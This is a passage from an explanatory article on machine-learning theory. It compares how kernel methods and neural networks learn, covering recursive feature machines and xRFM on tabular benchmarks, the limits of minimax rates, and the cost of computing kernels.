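A target whose tail falls slowly can still be sparse, since a few of the later coefficients could account for most of the remainder. The tail alone implies only that p is at most about 1.7. Inserting the exponents from the dogs-and-horses task into the formulas for sparse series gives a rough guess at p. The network's exponent of 0.307 corresponds to p = 1.4, and the infinite-width kernel's 0.213 corresponds to β = 0.27. These values are consistent with a mildly sparse target. They don't measure sparsity, because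 they come from classification errors and because a network that finds relevant directions could produce the same difference between the two exponents.

### Tables of data and recursive feature machines

Tabular data, such as medical records or house prices, are the main area where kernels have matched or beaten networks. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2022, a preprint of their 2024 *Science* paper) compared methods on 121 classification tasks with about 29 input variables on average. A fixed Laplace kernel, which measures similarity by exp(−γ‖x − z‖), averaged 83.8% accuracy, compared with 82.7% for the NTK, 82.0% for random forests and 79.4% for fully connected networks.

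Their own method, the recursive feature machine (RFM), did best, with 85.4%. It adds feature learning to a kernel by changing how the kernel measures distance:

1. Fit kernel regression with the squared distance (x − z)ᵀM(x − z), starting with the identity matrix for M.
2. At every training input, compute the gradient g of the fitted function, and set M to the average of the matrices ggᵀ.
3. Repeat with the new M.

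Suppose a function of two variables has gradient (3, 3) everywhere, so it depends only on x₁ + x₂. Then every entry of M is 9. Two points that differ by (1, −1) have distance 0, because moving in that direction does not change the function, while points that differ by (1, 1) have distance 6. The coordinate re-weighting of Zhu and colleagues keeps only the diagonal of M, so it would give both pairs the same distance.

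Radhakrishnan and colleagues based this method on their observation that, if W is a layer's weight matrix after training, WᵀW is approximately proportional to the average of ggᵀ, where g is the gradient with respect to that layer's input. For networks with five hidden layers trained on the 121 tasks, the median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85. The proofs cover only special cases, such as training one layer at a time. The RFM imitates only the first layer, and its success suggests that features of deeper layers add little on tables like these.

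Zhu and colleagues showed that even a poor first fit can reveal the relevant coordinates. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (2026) proves a similar result for functions that depend on a few unknown directions. The first kernel fit mainly captures the simpler polynomial part of such a function, but its gradients reveal the relevant directions. One update then stretches the inputs along those directions and leaves the others nearly unchanged.

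Other researchers have changed the update rule. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) derives an alternative from first principles. *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) aims to narrow the gap to networks on mathematical tasks with corrupted data, where the standard update still performs worse.

The most successful version of RFM on tabular data is *xRFM* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), which divides the data with a tree before fitting. At each branch, it finds the direction in which a preliminary fit varies most and splits the data at the median along it. It then fits a separate RFM to each final group of at most about 60,000 samples, so different regions can use different features. In the paper's example, the function depends on x₁, x₃ and x₅ when x₀ is positive, and on x₉, x₁₁ and x₁₃ otherwise. A single RFM finds all seven relevant variables but doesn't separate the two cases,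 while xRFM learns to split on x₀ first.

On the TALENT benchmark, xRFM was compared with tuned networks, boosted trees and other methods, 32 in all including xRFM. It had the lowest error over 100 regression tasks and ranked third over 200 classification tasks. It also beat plain kernel ridge regression and the original RFM by a statistically significant margin. This is the clearest evidence from real data that feature learning improves a kernel. But some of the gain over the original RFM comes from new kernels and more tuning, so that gain does not measure the value of local features alone.

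By 2026, the leading methods for tabular data had changed again. TabArena is a public benchmark of 51 datasets with up to 100,000 rows, and *TabPFN-3* (2026) lists xRFM and boosted trees among the methods compared on it. In September, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reported that the top ten were all tabular foundation models, which are networks pretrained on many other tables, or AutoML systems, which automatically tune and combine several kinds of model. These rankings don't show whether a network or a kernel learns more from n samples, because the pretrained networks also learned from other tables.

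### What worst-case rates leave out

Minimax rates omit several factors that can change which method is better on a real task, and most of these factors reduce the network's advantage.

Constant factors tend to favour kernels on small samples. Suppose the kernel in the dogs-and-horses task had half the network's error at 1,000 pictures. With exponents of 0.213 for the kernel and 0.307 for the network, the network would not catch up until about 1.6 million pictures. Logarithmic factors also favour kernels, but they matter less in practice because most of them are probably artefacts of the proofs.

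The typical function is usually easier than the hardest one, which also narrows the gap. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, predict a kernel's error on a particular task. They describe the target as a sum of polynomials in the data's principal directions. If γᵢ is the variance of the inputs along direction i, a polynomial of degree αᵢ in each direction has an eigenvalue of approximately

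c · γ₁^α₁ · γ₂^α₂ · …,

where c depends on the kernel and the total degree. The number of samples needed to learn the polynomial is roughly proportional to one over this eigenvalue. A quadratic function of a direction with variance 0.5 thus takes about a hundredth as many samples as the same function of a direction with variance 0.05.

Karkada and colleagues proved the approximation for Gaussian inputs in two limiting cases. The approximation also predicted kernel learning curves, including their constants, on CIFAR-5m, ImageNet and photographs of house numbers. Kernels learn quickly when the target depends mainly on directions in which the inputs vary a lot, so a network that can find the relevant directions can improve on them more when those directions have low variance. But fully connected networks that learned features still learned polynomials of the CIFAR-5m inputs in the order predicted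 for kernels.

The dimension of the input distribution also matters. If CIFAR-10 images filled a 3,072-dimensional cube, the minimax exponent for functions of bounded slope would be 0.0007, and neither deep networks nor linear estimators would learn anything useful. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) attributes the much larger measured exponents to the low intrinsic dimension of the data. Low dimension speeds up both methods, but it also removes much of the disadvantage that linear estimators have in high-dimensional theorems. The paper also found that merging classes into broader ones did not change the exponent. This suggests that networks may learn mainly the structure of the inputs, in which case the sparsity of the target would explain little of their speed.

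The theorems assume fixed output noise, but labels for clear photographs contain very little noise. For a single jump in one dimension, low noise removes the gap between linear and nonlinear methods. At σ = 0.01 and n = 1,000, the best moving average uses only about one observation, and its risk is of order 1/n, like that of the best nonlinear method. Low noise helps a linear estimator much less when the function varies in an unknown direction, because the estimator's predictions still lie in an n-dimensional space even if the outputs are exact.

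Pretraining usually widens the gap between deep networks and linear estimators in practice, because a network can bring features learned from other data to a new task. A kernel method can also use features from a frozen pretrained network. The resulting estimator is still linear in the new outputs, so the linear lower bounds still apply. But if the features suit the task, the target may be far from the functions on which the estimator does badly.

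The convergence rates do not account for computation, which has favoured networks on images. Adlam and colleagues report that computing a Myrtle kernel for CIFAR-10 takes about 300 hours on a graphics processor, compared with less than a minute for a simple Gaussian kernel. Storing one of their kernels for five million pictures took about 100 terabytes. For kernels with pooling, the computation needed to compare two pictures grows with the square of the number of pixels, so pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet, would need 2,401 times as much per pair as CIFAR-10's 32 by 32 pictures.
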